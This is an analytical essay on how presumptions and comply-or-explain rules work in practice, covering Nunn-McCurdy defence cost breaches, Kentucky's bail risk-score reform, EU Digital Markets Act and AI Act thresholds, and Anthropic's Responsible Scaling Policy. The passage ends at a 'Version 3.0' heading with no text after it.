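Certification can also be the right decision. Suppose the department expects a weapon to cost $10 billion, spends $6 billion and then learns that finishing it will cost another $8 billion. A rival design would cost $9 billion from scratch. The department should finish the first weapon, even though its total cost of $14 billion is 40% over the estimate and the rival would have been the better choice at the start. All five findings likewise concern whether to continue the programme, not whether anyone would have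 approved it at its new price.

A contractor or a service that expects the department to finish what it starts therefore has a reason to offer a low estimate. This is the same problem as in Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain example. Delay strengthens the incentive, because the new weapon becomes harder to cancel as the old one ages. Minuteman's age made Sentinel harder to cancel in 2024 than it would have been in 2020.

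A high rate of certification is therefore consistent with careful reviews, but it does show that the threat of termination is weak. A contractor could reasonably discount that threat when deciding how optimistic to make an estimate.

### Effects short of cancellation

Sentinel is the best evidence that the review is useful. The Air Force had reported cost growth of 37%, but the reassessment the law required found 81%. Congress learned the larger number within six months, along with the department's explanation of why the launch facilities had become so expensive. The programme also lost its approval to be in development, which was a setback, though less drastic than cancellation.

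Explanations have improved since 2009, at least for some programmes. GAO found that the new root cause analyses contained more detail about breaches than was previously available. But the Congressional Research Service found that explanations in the cost reports from 2012 to 2022 varied widely. Some included technical details, while others gave cost growth as the only reason for the breach. The latter are boilerplate, because a breach is cost growth by definition. Some of these reports probably concerned significant breaches, for which the law does not require a root cause analysis.

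The law also seems to have encouraged earlier caution. By 2011 the Joint Staff, which supports the heads of the armed services, had set up a "trip wire" process to examine cost growth before a programme reached even the significant threshold. It would have had little reason to do this if a breach had no consequences for the programme.

It is less clear whether caution reduced the number of breaches. Breaches fell from an average of 5.7 a year in 1997–2009 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. The earlier average includes a surge in 2005 and 2006, when Congress tightened the law's measure of cost growth, but without those two years it would still be 4.3.

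Critical breaches fell by 60%, from 3 a year to 1.2, and significant breaches fell by 55%, from 2.7 to 1.2. If the duty to terminate had caused the fall, significant breaches should have held steady or increased, because only critical breaches put a programme at risk of termination. The similar falls suggest a common cause, such as better estimates or fewer programmes under the law. Smaller programmes, and those on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, may not have to report under Nunn-McCurdy. With only 24 breaches in the later period, however, this comparison could easily miss a modest effect of the duty.

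Repeat breaches are evidence against the idea that restructuring fixes programmes. In GAO's data, programmes that had already breached at least once accounted for 27 of the 74 breaches. Some of these were probably the same cost growth crossing a second threshold, or showing up under the tighter rules of 2006. Sullivan seems right that the process is useful for holding programmes to account and restructuring them, but limited because most are already in serious trouble by the time it begins.

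### Resetting the baseline

Until 2006 the department could avoid a breach more easily by revising the baseline. If a programme's unit cost rose by 14% and the department adopted the new figure as the baseline, measured growth would return to zero. After three such rounds the cost would be 48% higher than at the start, without the programme ever having reached the 15% threshold.

Congress responded by adding the original baseline as a second benchmark and restricting changes to it. Under the current rules, the third round would be a significant breach, because 48% is above 30%, and a fourth would be a critical one. The department reported 17 breaches for 2005, the first year under the new rule, and 13 of them were against the original baseline. In 2006, 9 out of 10 were. This is strong evidence that revised baselines had been hiding a lot of cost growth, whether or not officials had revised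 them for that purpose.

The department can still revise a baseline after a breach, as long as it tells Congress. If Sentinel's new baseline were $214 million per missile, the next critical breach would come at about $268 million, or 2.3 times the 2020 estimate. A new baseline is necessary because a programme permanently in breach would trigger no further warnings. But resetting the baseline after each certification also lets costs grow further before the next breach.

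There is weaker evidence that officials time their reports to avoid a breach. No programme breached in 2000, the last full year of the Clinton administration, and 11 did in 2001. Four breached in 2008 and eight in 2009, after the next change of party. Outgoing officials might have left bad news for their successors. However, the department did not submit its full annual reports during either transition, which would have pushed some breaches into a later year. It also said that the new leadership in 2001 had chosen to fund programmes according to higher, independent cost estimates. If so, several of those programmes already had cost problems before 2001 and breached only when the department adopted more realistic estimates.

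### Limiting second certifications

A 2025 bill by Representatives John Garamendi and Carlos Gimenez would have barred the Secretary from certifying a programme after a second critical breach and required the Secretary to publish the report behind every certification online, according to the text on congress.wiki. The House adopted much of the bill as an amendment that year but dropped the ban on second certifications. The amendment would also have shortened the deadline for reporting breaches from 45 days to 30 and applied the law to the cost of operating weapons as well as buying them. The 45-day deadline was still in force in September 2026.

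The House tried again to amend the Nunn-McCurdy Act in its defence bill for 2027, which passed by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026. POGO had asked for faster reporting, the inclusion of operating costs and a vote of Congress to keep any programme that had a second critical breach. It said in September that the bill contained two of the three. The Senate committee's version left the act unchanged, and the two chambers had yet to negotiate a final text.

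A flat ban on second certifications would turn the presumption into an automatic trigger, which could cancel a sound programme because the Army had twice decided to buy fewer shells. Requiring a vote of Congress instead would avoid this and take the final decision away from the department that wants the weapon. It might not lead to many cancellations, since members of Congress often represent the places where contractors build the weapons.

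## Bail decisions in Kentucky

Kentucky's judges make tens of thousands of bail decisions a year, enough to measure how a presumption affects decisions, whereas a Secretary of Defense rules on only a few breached programmes in a term. In June 2011 the state's House Bill 463 required judges to consider a risk score for each defendant. It also made release without money bail the default for people at low or moderate risk, though judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason. Release without money bail rose sharply when the law took effect, but judges still overrode the default more often than they followed it, and within five years more than half of the increase had disappeared.

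### How the score worked

Money bail is a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail before trial. Kentucky bans commercial bail bond companies, so a defendant who cannot raise the money usually stays in jail. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes how judges set bail at the time of the reform. A pretrial officer, who worked for the court, interviewed the defendant, calculated the score and phoned a judge within 24 hours of the booking. The judge heard about the charges and the incident and decided within a few minutes.

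The score came from twelve yes-or-no questions and ran from 0 to 24.

| Points | Finding |
|---|---|
| 7 | New charge while another case is pending |
| 3 | Past conviction for felony escape |
| 2 each | No verified local address for the past year; missed court date or active warrant in a criminal case; past misdemeanour convictions; history of drug or alcohol abuse |
| 1 each | No verified means of support; current charge is a serious felony; missed court date for a traffic offence; past felony convictions; past violent crime convictions; on probation or parole for a felony |

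A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. For example, a defendant with a pending case, an old misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug abuse and no verified address would score 7 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 13, and the presumption of release would apply. If the same defendant also had no verified income, the score would be 14 and the presumption would not apply. The judge would hear only "moderate" or "high", not the score.

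About 90% of cases fell below the cut-off of 14, but judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail before the law. Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice. The legislature was therefore asking for a large change. It wanted to save money because Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown by 45% between 2000 and 2010.

### The presumption and how to override it

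The 2011 law, in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options*, applies its strongest default to a defendant who "poses low risk of flight, is likely to appear for trial" and is unlikely to endanger others. The court "shall order" release without money up front, either on an unsecured bond, where the defendant owes money only after breaking the conditions of release, or on recognizance, which is a promise to return. Moderate-risk defendants get the same terms, but the court must also consider measures such as GPS monitoring.

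This wording ties the presumption to the defendant's risk, which the judge decides after considering the score. On a literal reading, the default did not apply when a judge thought that someone with a low score might flee. The words "flight risk" were then a sufficient explanation, and Albright reports that a few such words to the officer on the phone were enough in practice.

The law is written as a rebuttable presumption, but it worked more like a comply-or-explain duty, because any stated reason let the judge depart from the default. The judge's reasons also lacked an audience, since the defendant, who had the most to gain from challenging a bad one, was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charges. If the defendant had not paid within 24 hours, the officer told the court, and the judge could change the bail. A related rule for some drug charges, in Justia's *Pretrial release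 of defendant charged with offense for which conviction may result*, is more demanding on paper, because the court must document its reasons for denying release.

Before House Bill 463, Kentucky already had a weaker presumption against money bail. Justia's *Release on personal recognizance or unsecured bail bond* (2011) reproduces a general rule, apparently in force since at least 1996, that courts release anyone charged with an offence without money bail unless they decide, at their discretion, that the person might not return to court. Judges still set money bail in most cases, so House Bill 463 tested whether a presumption would work better with a score and a cut-off.

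### A rise in releases that faded

The law professor Megan Stevenson published the first major evaluation, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, in 2018. She compared bail decisions before and after the law took effect in June 2011, using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges' habits, crime and the mix of defendants normally change slowly, so an abrupt change in bail decisions that month is good evidence that the law caused it.

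The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. The number of people who left jail rose much less, since many of those who no longer had to pay would probably have found the money. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that full compliance would have raised the release rate by 37 points, but it rose by only 4. The median judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time.

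By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial 13-point rise had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. This is probably right, but a comparison over time is less convincing for a slow decline than for a sudden jump, because other things had years to change. Kentucky also replaced its score with the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so judges in 2016 were responding to a different tool.

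The effect faded, so judging such a rule by its early results can be misleading. An evaluation in late 2011 would have found a clear success. But the procedure made an override no harder the hundredth time than the first, and a judge who had used the same two words many times had little reason to reconsider them.

Judges had some basis for overriding the score, since Stevenson found that missed court dates and new crimes before trial increased along with releases. One Kentucky judge quoted in Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found it hard to defer to a mathematical model that the judge did not really understand. But if judges had mainly been correcting the score's errors, it is hard to see why they would have found so many more errors in 2016 than in 2011.

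### Separating the presumption from the score

Stevenson's comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed in June 2011, including the duty to consider the score. Albright wanted to isolate the effect of the default of release for low- and moderate-risk defendants, which she calls the recommendation. Kentucky was unusually well suited to this because officers had calculated the score in the same way since March 2011 and judges could already ask for it before the June change.

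Albright studied first bail decisions from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, with about 142,000 cases in her main comparison. House Bill 463 also directed police to issue citations rather than arrest people for many minor offences, which would have removed some of the easiest cases from the judges' workload. She excluded those offences so that the cases before and after the law were comparable.

Her first method compares the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk ones, who never had a presumption in their favour. Anything that made judges more lenient in general should have affected both groups. Release without money bail rose by about 16 percentage points more in the first group, from a starting rate of 31%, while judges' treatment of high-risk defendants hardly changed. By these figures, judges still overrode the presumption in roughly half of the cases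 it covered.

The second method looks only at defendants near the cut-off. Someone who scores 13 is almost the same risk as someone who scores 14, so a sudden difference in their treatment probably comes from the line between them. But the line also separated "moderate" from "high" before the law, when no presumption existed, and people just above it were more likely to have a felony record. Albright therefore subtracted the earlier difference from the later one:

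- after the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 points more likely to get release without money bail
- before the law, they were 6.5 points more likely
- the difference, 6.2 points, is her estimate of the recommendation's effect at the margin

Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 got release without money bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of almost 40%.

A remaining problem is that some judges never heard the score before the law, so for them the law introduced the score and the presumption together. Albright estimated how common this was from the other cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes but the presumption applies on both sides. The label "low" instead of "moderate" made a difference of 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the score in about 80% of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). After allowing for the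 other 20%, the estimated effect at the margin is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points, an increase of 30–40%.

These bounds are less precise than they look because they treat each estimate as exact, even though Albright had less than three months of data from before the law and those months included few high-risk cases. A simpler check supports her conclusion. Judges could easily tell without a score that someone with no risk factors and a misdemeanour charge was low risk, yet release without money bail rose in these cases too, by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

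### Reasons or protection from blame

If judges already knew the risk, the presumption must have changed something other than their predictions. Albright suggests that it reduced the blame for a mistake. Kentucky elects its judges, and a released defendant who commits a crime is a visible error, while nobody can know whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In her model, a judge sets money bail when

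chance that bail keeps the defendant in jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone < chance of misconduct if released × cost to the judge of the blame

Suppose a judge expects 1 unit of criticism for jailing a defendant and 4 units if a released defendant commits misconduct. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, and the chance of misconduct after release is 20%. The expected criticism is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for money bail and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 for release, so the judge sets money bail. If the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release, the criticism for misconduct might fall to 2 units. The expected criticism for release is then 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the judge chooses release, even though the judge's view of the defendant hasn't changed.

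This is plausible and has some anecdotal support. Judges in New York City have said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. But the duty to give a reason would push in the same direction by adding a burden to the left-hand side. The duty and the presumption took effect on the same day and applied to the same cases, so neither Stevenson's study nor Albright's can separate their effects. Some judges may also have followed the default simply because the law said "shall".

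The best guess is that the duty to give reasons had little effect, since a judge could meet it with two words on the phone. A direct test would keep the presumption everywhere and require written reasons from a randomly chosen half of the judges. Kentucky's reform included no such test, so its results are better evidence about defaults that are easy to override than about requiring explanations.

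### Who got the benefit of the presumption

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found that the law increased racial differences, even though its uniform default gave people with the same score the same recommendation. The law raised release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants with low or moderate scores but by only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges had treated the two groups similarly before the law. Afterwards, white defendants below the cut-off were 10 points more likely than Black defendants to get release without money bail, and the gap appeared among people with identical scores. There was no consistent gap above the cut-off, where judges had no presumption to override.

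Most of the racial gap in the law's effect came from differences in how much judges followed the law. A judge's response to the presumption was about 4 points smaller for every 10-point increase in the share of the judge's defendants who were Black. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, the gap shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson also found no remaining effect on racial disparities after allowing trends to differ between courts. Albright could not establish why judges who saw a higher share of Black defendants responded less, and this link was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether a county was rural.

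In Albright's 2019 analysis of about 383,000 decisions on male defendants, differences between judges explained most of the new gap for low-risk defendants, but for moderate-risk defendants a gap remained even when the same judge was deciding. She has since put that paper aside, and the 2025 version of her later study leaves out the analysis of race, so the finding about individual judges is tentative. The evidence that the benefits were unequal across the state is stronger.

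A statewide count of overrides would have missed all of this. An audit would need to compare override rates for people with the same score, first between judges and then within each judge's cases, because the two kinds of disparity call for different remedies. The state can press courts that ignore the law, but if one judge treats similar defendants differently, someone has to examine that judge's reasons. The court data that Albright used recorded the bail decision but not what the judge and the officer discussed, so she could count overrides but not assess the explanations.

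### Automatic release and the current law

Kentucky has also tried release without a judge's decision. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which was within the margin of error. For minor charges, then, removing the judge's override appears to have greatly reduced detention with a modest rise in missed court dates. But these defendants were easier cases than many of those covered by House Bill 463, so the results do not show that automatic release would work for everyone below the cut-off.

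For other defendants, practice still varies widely. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that nearly 60% of cases were subject to money bail, and *Justice on a Budget*, an article in the Kentucky Law Journal, reports that rates of release without money bail in 2018 ranged from 17% to 65% in neighbouring counties. The presumption itself has survived. Under the text on FindLaw in June 2026, courts still had to consider the risk assessment and release low- and moderate-risk defendants on the same terms.

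Legislators have proposed firmer rules. A bill from the Kentucky General Assembly (2025) for the 2026 session would remove the unsecured bond for some low-risk defendants, leaving release on recognizance as the default. An earlier bill, from the Kentucky General Assembly (2024), would have required pretrial officers to get a supervisor's approval before departing from the usual course and referring certain defendants to a judge. House Bill 463 placed no comparable requirement on judges.

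## Size thresholds in EU digital and AI law

In Kentucky, the judges who wanted to depart from the presumption of release also decided whether their own reasons were good enough. Two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the AI Act, separate these roles. A technology company that crosses a size threshold in either law takes on extra duties unless it persuades the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that the number is misleading in its case. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to do this under the DMA, while Apple and Microsoft succeeded for four services between them.

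### When a platform becomes a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) is meant to stop the largest digital platforms, called gatekeepers, from shutting out competitors or imposing unfair terms on businesses that depend on them. It covers ten types of digital service, including search engines, social networks, web browsers, operating systems and cloud computing. A company must meet three requirements to be designated a gatekeeper. Each requirement is a matter of judgement, and the Act attaches a threshold to each.

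| Requirement | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least 75 billion euros in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
| Important gateway between businesses and users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU |
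| Entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

A company that meets all three thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it as a gatekeeper. If the company does not notify, the Commission can still designate it based on the information available. Companies may not split up a service to stay below the thresholds.

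A gatekeeper has six months to comply with its duties, which include getting users' consent before combining their personal data from different services. Fines can reach 10% of global annual turnover, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026).

This procedure leaves little room for inaction bias, because the Commission has to designate a company that meets the thresholds unless the company has a good argument against designation.

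### What counts as a rebuttal

A company that meets the thresholds can submit arguments with its notification that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the underlying requirements. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can reject them within the same 45 working days. If they do, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it should try to finish within five months. The company avoids designation only if its arguments succeed in that investigation.

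The DMA also limits what companies may argue. The General Court (2024), the lower of the EU's two main courts, explained that they may use any evidence, quantitative or not, that relates directly to the presumptions. But they may not argue about how to define the market or claim that their conduct makes the economy more efficient. Those two questions take up much of an ordinary competition case, and legislators wanted the DMA to work faster than competition law.

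### TikTok's failed rebuttal

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that it should not be a gatekeeper. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, almost three times the threshold. On 5 September the Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments without an investigation and designated the company, which then sued.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024), a press release on the General Court's ruling that July, reports that one of ByteDance's three main arguments was that its high market value came mostly from China, while its EU turnover was low. The court replied that the market value, together with TikTok's many EU users, reflected the company's financial strength and its potential to earn money from those users. But it rejected the Commission's view that low EU turnover was irrelevant. Turnover below 7.5 billion euros could not defeat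 the presumption alone, because a company needs to meet only one of the two financial thresholds, but it could support other evidence.

ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because it was smaller than Facebook and Instagram and many of its users also used other platforms. The court pointed out that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of each rival and that young users spent more time on it than on other social networks.

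ByteDance argued that it was a challenger rather than an entrenched incumbent. Meta and Alphabet had copied TikTok's format in Reels and Shorts, which had both grown fast. This is good evidence that large rivals could compete with TikTok. But TikTok had kept growing despite them, and the court concluded that ByteDance had been a challenger in 2018 but was an established company by 2023.

The court found some errors in the Commission's assessment but held that they did not affect the outcome.

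### How strong the argument has to be

ByteDance wanted the Commission to open an investigation whenever a company raised doubts about the presumption. The General Court held instead that the company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, but does not have to disprove it conclusively.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At a hearing in May 2026, it argued that this standard would make rebuttal excessively difficult for any company, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small*. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that ByteDance's lawyer said 70% to 80% of TikTok users also used several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok.

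On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the court, proposed dismissing the appeal. His opinion covers only part of the case and does not bind the judges. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, reports that Biondi kept the General Court's standard but described it as requiring "genuinely compelling" arguments without easily identifiable weaknesses. Under the law, the Commission "may" investigate when a company meets the standard, but Biondi read this as an obligation, which gives companies some protection.

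Schrepel objects that the result reverses ordinary EU competition law, in which the authority must prove its case and a company can bring new evidence to court. Under Biondi's reading of the DMA, the company bears the burden and must submit all its evidence with the notification. This description is fair, and the rule on evidence is harsh for a company whose circumstances are changing. But designation subjects a company to rules without finding that it did anything wrong, so a lower burden on the authority is easier to justify than when it imposes a fine.

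### Microsoft's and Apple's successful rebuttals

Microsoft filed its notification on the same day as ByteDance. It accepted that Windows was a gateway but contested the presumption for its Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service. The Commission designated Windows in September 2023 and investigated the other three. On 12 February 2024, it decided not to designate any of them.

On the same day, the Commission decided not to designate Apple for its messaging service iMessage. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026) reports that a July 2026 ruling against Apple confirmed iMessage as a regulated messaging service. This presumably means iMessage belongs to a category the DMA covers, not that Apple has gatekeeper duties for it.

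The Commission's reasoning on Edge is public in some detail because Opera, a rival browser company, challenged the decision in court. If the Commission had designated Edge, Microsoft would have had to show its users a list of alternative browsers, probably including Opera.

Edge had well over 45 million users, but in December 2022 it accounted for only 5.8% of web page views in Europe, compared with 59% for Chrome and 22% for Safari. Edge also depended on Blink, the software that Chrome uses to display web pages, and Microsoft could not change Blink without approval from the project that manages it. When the Commission asked businesses and other market participants, fewer than a third called Edge important or crucial.

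Opera replied that Microsoft installs Edge on every Windows computer, opens links in it by default and showed users a message discouraging them from downloading a competitor. The court accepted these facts but found that the practices had too little effect on Edge's usage. Even on Windows computers, people spent 50% to 60% of their browsing time in Chrome and 20% to 30% in Edge. The court dismissed Opera's case in September 2026, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026) states that the Commission was entitled to rely on Edge's low usage.

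TikTok and Edge both met the thresholds, but their owners argued that each service was small compared with its rivals. TikTok was half the size of the leaders and had grown quickly, while Edge was about a tenth the size of Chrome. A fixed user threshold cannot account for this difference, because 45 million users is a large audience for some services and a small one for a browser that comes with Windows. An automatic trigger would have covered all four of Microsoft's services. If the Commission was right about the other three, the chance to rebut the presumption prevented three false alarms.

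Opera lost on the merits, but the General Court held that a competitor could challenge the Commission for accepting a rebuttal. Most of the other arrangements lack this safeguard.

### The Commission's own duty to give reasons

An authority that relies on a presumption must still explain its decision. Meta challenged its designation for the messaging app Messenger and the sales platform Marketplace. In June 2026 the General Court upheld the designation for Messenger and annulled it for Marketplace, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026).

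At the end of July 2023, five weeks before the Commission's decision, Meta limited the number of listings each Marketplace user could publish. The change removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years and did not concretely analyse what had changed. The court held that this was an error of law and that the Commission had given too little reasoning for Meta to understand the decision or for judges to review it.

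The ruling had little practical effect because the Commission had already ended Marketplace's designation in April 2025, when it no longer had enough business users, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026). But the gatekeeper duties had applied since March 2024, so Meta had spent about thirteen months complying with a designation that the court later annulled.

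Whatever Meta's motive, the change shows that a company can influence the indicator as well as argue about it. The ban on splitting services does not obviously cover a limit on listings, which could also be an ordinary product decision.

### Cloud services below the thresholds

The Commission can also designate a company below the thresholds, but it must then show that the company meets the three requirements. It considers factors such as network effects, access to data and how hard it is for customers to switch. It should aim to share its preliminary findings within six months and finish within twelve.

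On 18 November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into the two largest cloud providers in the EU, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure. The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026) reports that they fell short of the criteria for users and revenue. Revenue cannot have been decisive, because both parent companies are worth far more than 75 billion euros. The obstacle was probably the number of users, since cloud providers sell mainly to other businesses, and people who use a shop's or hospital's website do not usually know whose servers it runs on.

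The Commission designated both services on 8 December 2026. In *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*, it cites their leading position for nearly two decades and technical features that make it hard for customers to leave, and says large investments in AI services reinforce this position. Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court, while Microsoft criticised the Commission for leaving out Google Cloud (Faisal, 2026, *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers*). A separate investigation into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing is still open, according to Kirkwood.

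The whole process took almost thirteen months, compared with about nine weeks for TikTok. The lack of a presumption made it longer, although some of the time went on questions that would have needed answers anyway, such as how dependent customers were.

The DMA's list of services includes virtual assistants and search engines but has no category for AI models or chatbots. The Commission asked for views on AI in its 2025 consultation on reviewing the law. It could try to fit a chatbot into an existing category, or investigate whether to add a new one and then propose an amendment.

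### The AI Act's compute threshold

The EU's 2024 AI Act has a similar presumption for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps.

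Developers can estimate this figure with a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it is trained on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. A company planning a large training run may therefore have to report before the model exists. The DMA normally waits for three years of user numbers, by which time a platform is already established. Compute gives a much earlier warning, but it doesn't measure what the model can do.

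The rebuttal process closely follows the DMA's. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects them, the provider must test the model for dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The provider can later ask for a reassessment. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using factors such as its performance on benchmarks and its number of users.

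By the end of 2025, the Commission had not changed the threshold and no provider had publicly won a rebuttal. This is little evidence of how hard rebuttal is, because under the law as adopted the Commission could not fine providers of these models until August 2026, and a company with one of the most advanced models would have had a weak case.

Rebuttals should become easier for other companies over time. Because the law compares each model with the most advanced ones, a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations might have been near the frontier in 2023 but far behind it in 2026. Its provider could make the same argument Microsoft made about Edge. If many providers did so, the Commission would have good reason to raise the threshold. But better training methods let developers build more capable models with less compute, so a higher threshold could miss some dangerous ones.

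### Signing the code or explaining

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Once the duties apply, a provider that has signed the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Providers that have not signed must show the Commission that they have other adequate means of complying.

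In guidelines from the same month, the Commission expects non-signatories to explain how their measures satisfy the law, for example by comparing them with the code's measures one by one. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information. This is a stricter comply-or-explain duty than the one in UK corporate governance, because an AI company that rejects the Code of Practice still has to obey the AI Act and can only explain why it chose a different way of doing so.

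About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

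In his statement, Kaplan explained why Meta rejected the code but not how Meta would comply with the law without it. Like several other developers, Meta had published a framework for managing the risks of its most advanced models in February 2025, but the framework predates the code and so contains no comparison with it.

Meta may have given the Commission a fuller explanation in private, which is all the law requires. The Commission is a much stronger reviewer than a company's shareholders because it has technical staff and can impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover. But the main weakness of the arrangement as a comply-or-explain duty is that, if the explanations stay confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether they are any good or whether the Commission is treating similar companies alike.

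### What the burden of proof changes

The same conduct has different results under a bare duty to explain and under the DMA, where the company bears the burden of proof.

| The company's response | Bare duty to explain | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | A breach of the duty, but no new obligations | Designation |
| A weak argument | No new obligations | Designation within 45 working days |
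| A strong argument | No new obligations | An investigation, with no designation in the meantime |
| A court challenge | Usually unnecessary | Obligations apply unless a judge suspends them |

The default therefore does not always apply while a company contests it. Microsoft's arguments were strong enough to justify a five-month investigation, during which it had no gatekeeper duties for Edge. ByteDance asked the General Court to suspend its designation, but the court's president refused in February 2024 because the company had not shown that the matter was urgent, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *CJEU*. The compliance deadline was then a month away, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court Dismisses TikTok's Request for Interim Measures*. By the time Biondi gave his opinion on the appeal, the duties had applied to TikTok for more than two and a half years.

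The AI Act does not provide for a pause while the Commission considers a provider's arguments, so the Act's duties appear to apply from the start. This matters more for AI models than for browsers, because a developer could release a model and replace it within five months.

Putting the default into effect also changes who gains from delay. A company that only has to explain itself can benefit from a long argument, but ByteDance wanted a quick ruling and offered to drop some of its claims for a faster procedure. It got a judgment eight months after it sued. The drawback is that a company with a good case may have to comply for a long time before a court agrees, as Meta did with Marketplace.

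## Anthropic's safety policy, from a pause commitment to public reports

Anthropic writes the Responsible Scaling Policy that governs its AI models, decides whether it has crossed the policy's thresholds, and can amend the policy if it dislikes the consequences. ByteDance, by contrast, had to persuade the European Commission that TikTok was not a gatekeeper. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. This promise was close to an automatic trigger. In February 2026 the company replaced the pause with a duty to explain, and less than nine months later it announced that it had met a threshold under the new rules.

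### The promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

Anthropic's original policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each level with safeguards against misuse and theft, called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment.

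Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to show that a model did not need stronger safeguards. Under the May 2025 version, a model could stay under the existing safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it applied the next level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed a capability threshold for weapons.

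However, the trigger was never fully automatic, because the policy had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones, and would then press the US government to regulate.

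Anthropic could also rewrite the requirements. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that in October 2024 the company downgraded one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help. If a model reached it, Anthropic would no longer automatically apply stronger safeguards, but would test the model further and prepare those safeguards faster. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the greater danger came from large numbers of people using one without safeguards. This may be right, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied the standard. Congress had to stop the Pentagon from avoiding breaches by revising its cost baselines, but nobody outside Anthropic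 has that power over its policy.

### Version 3.0

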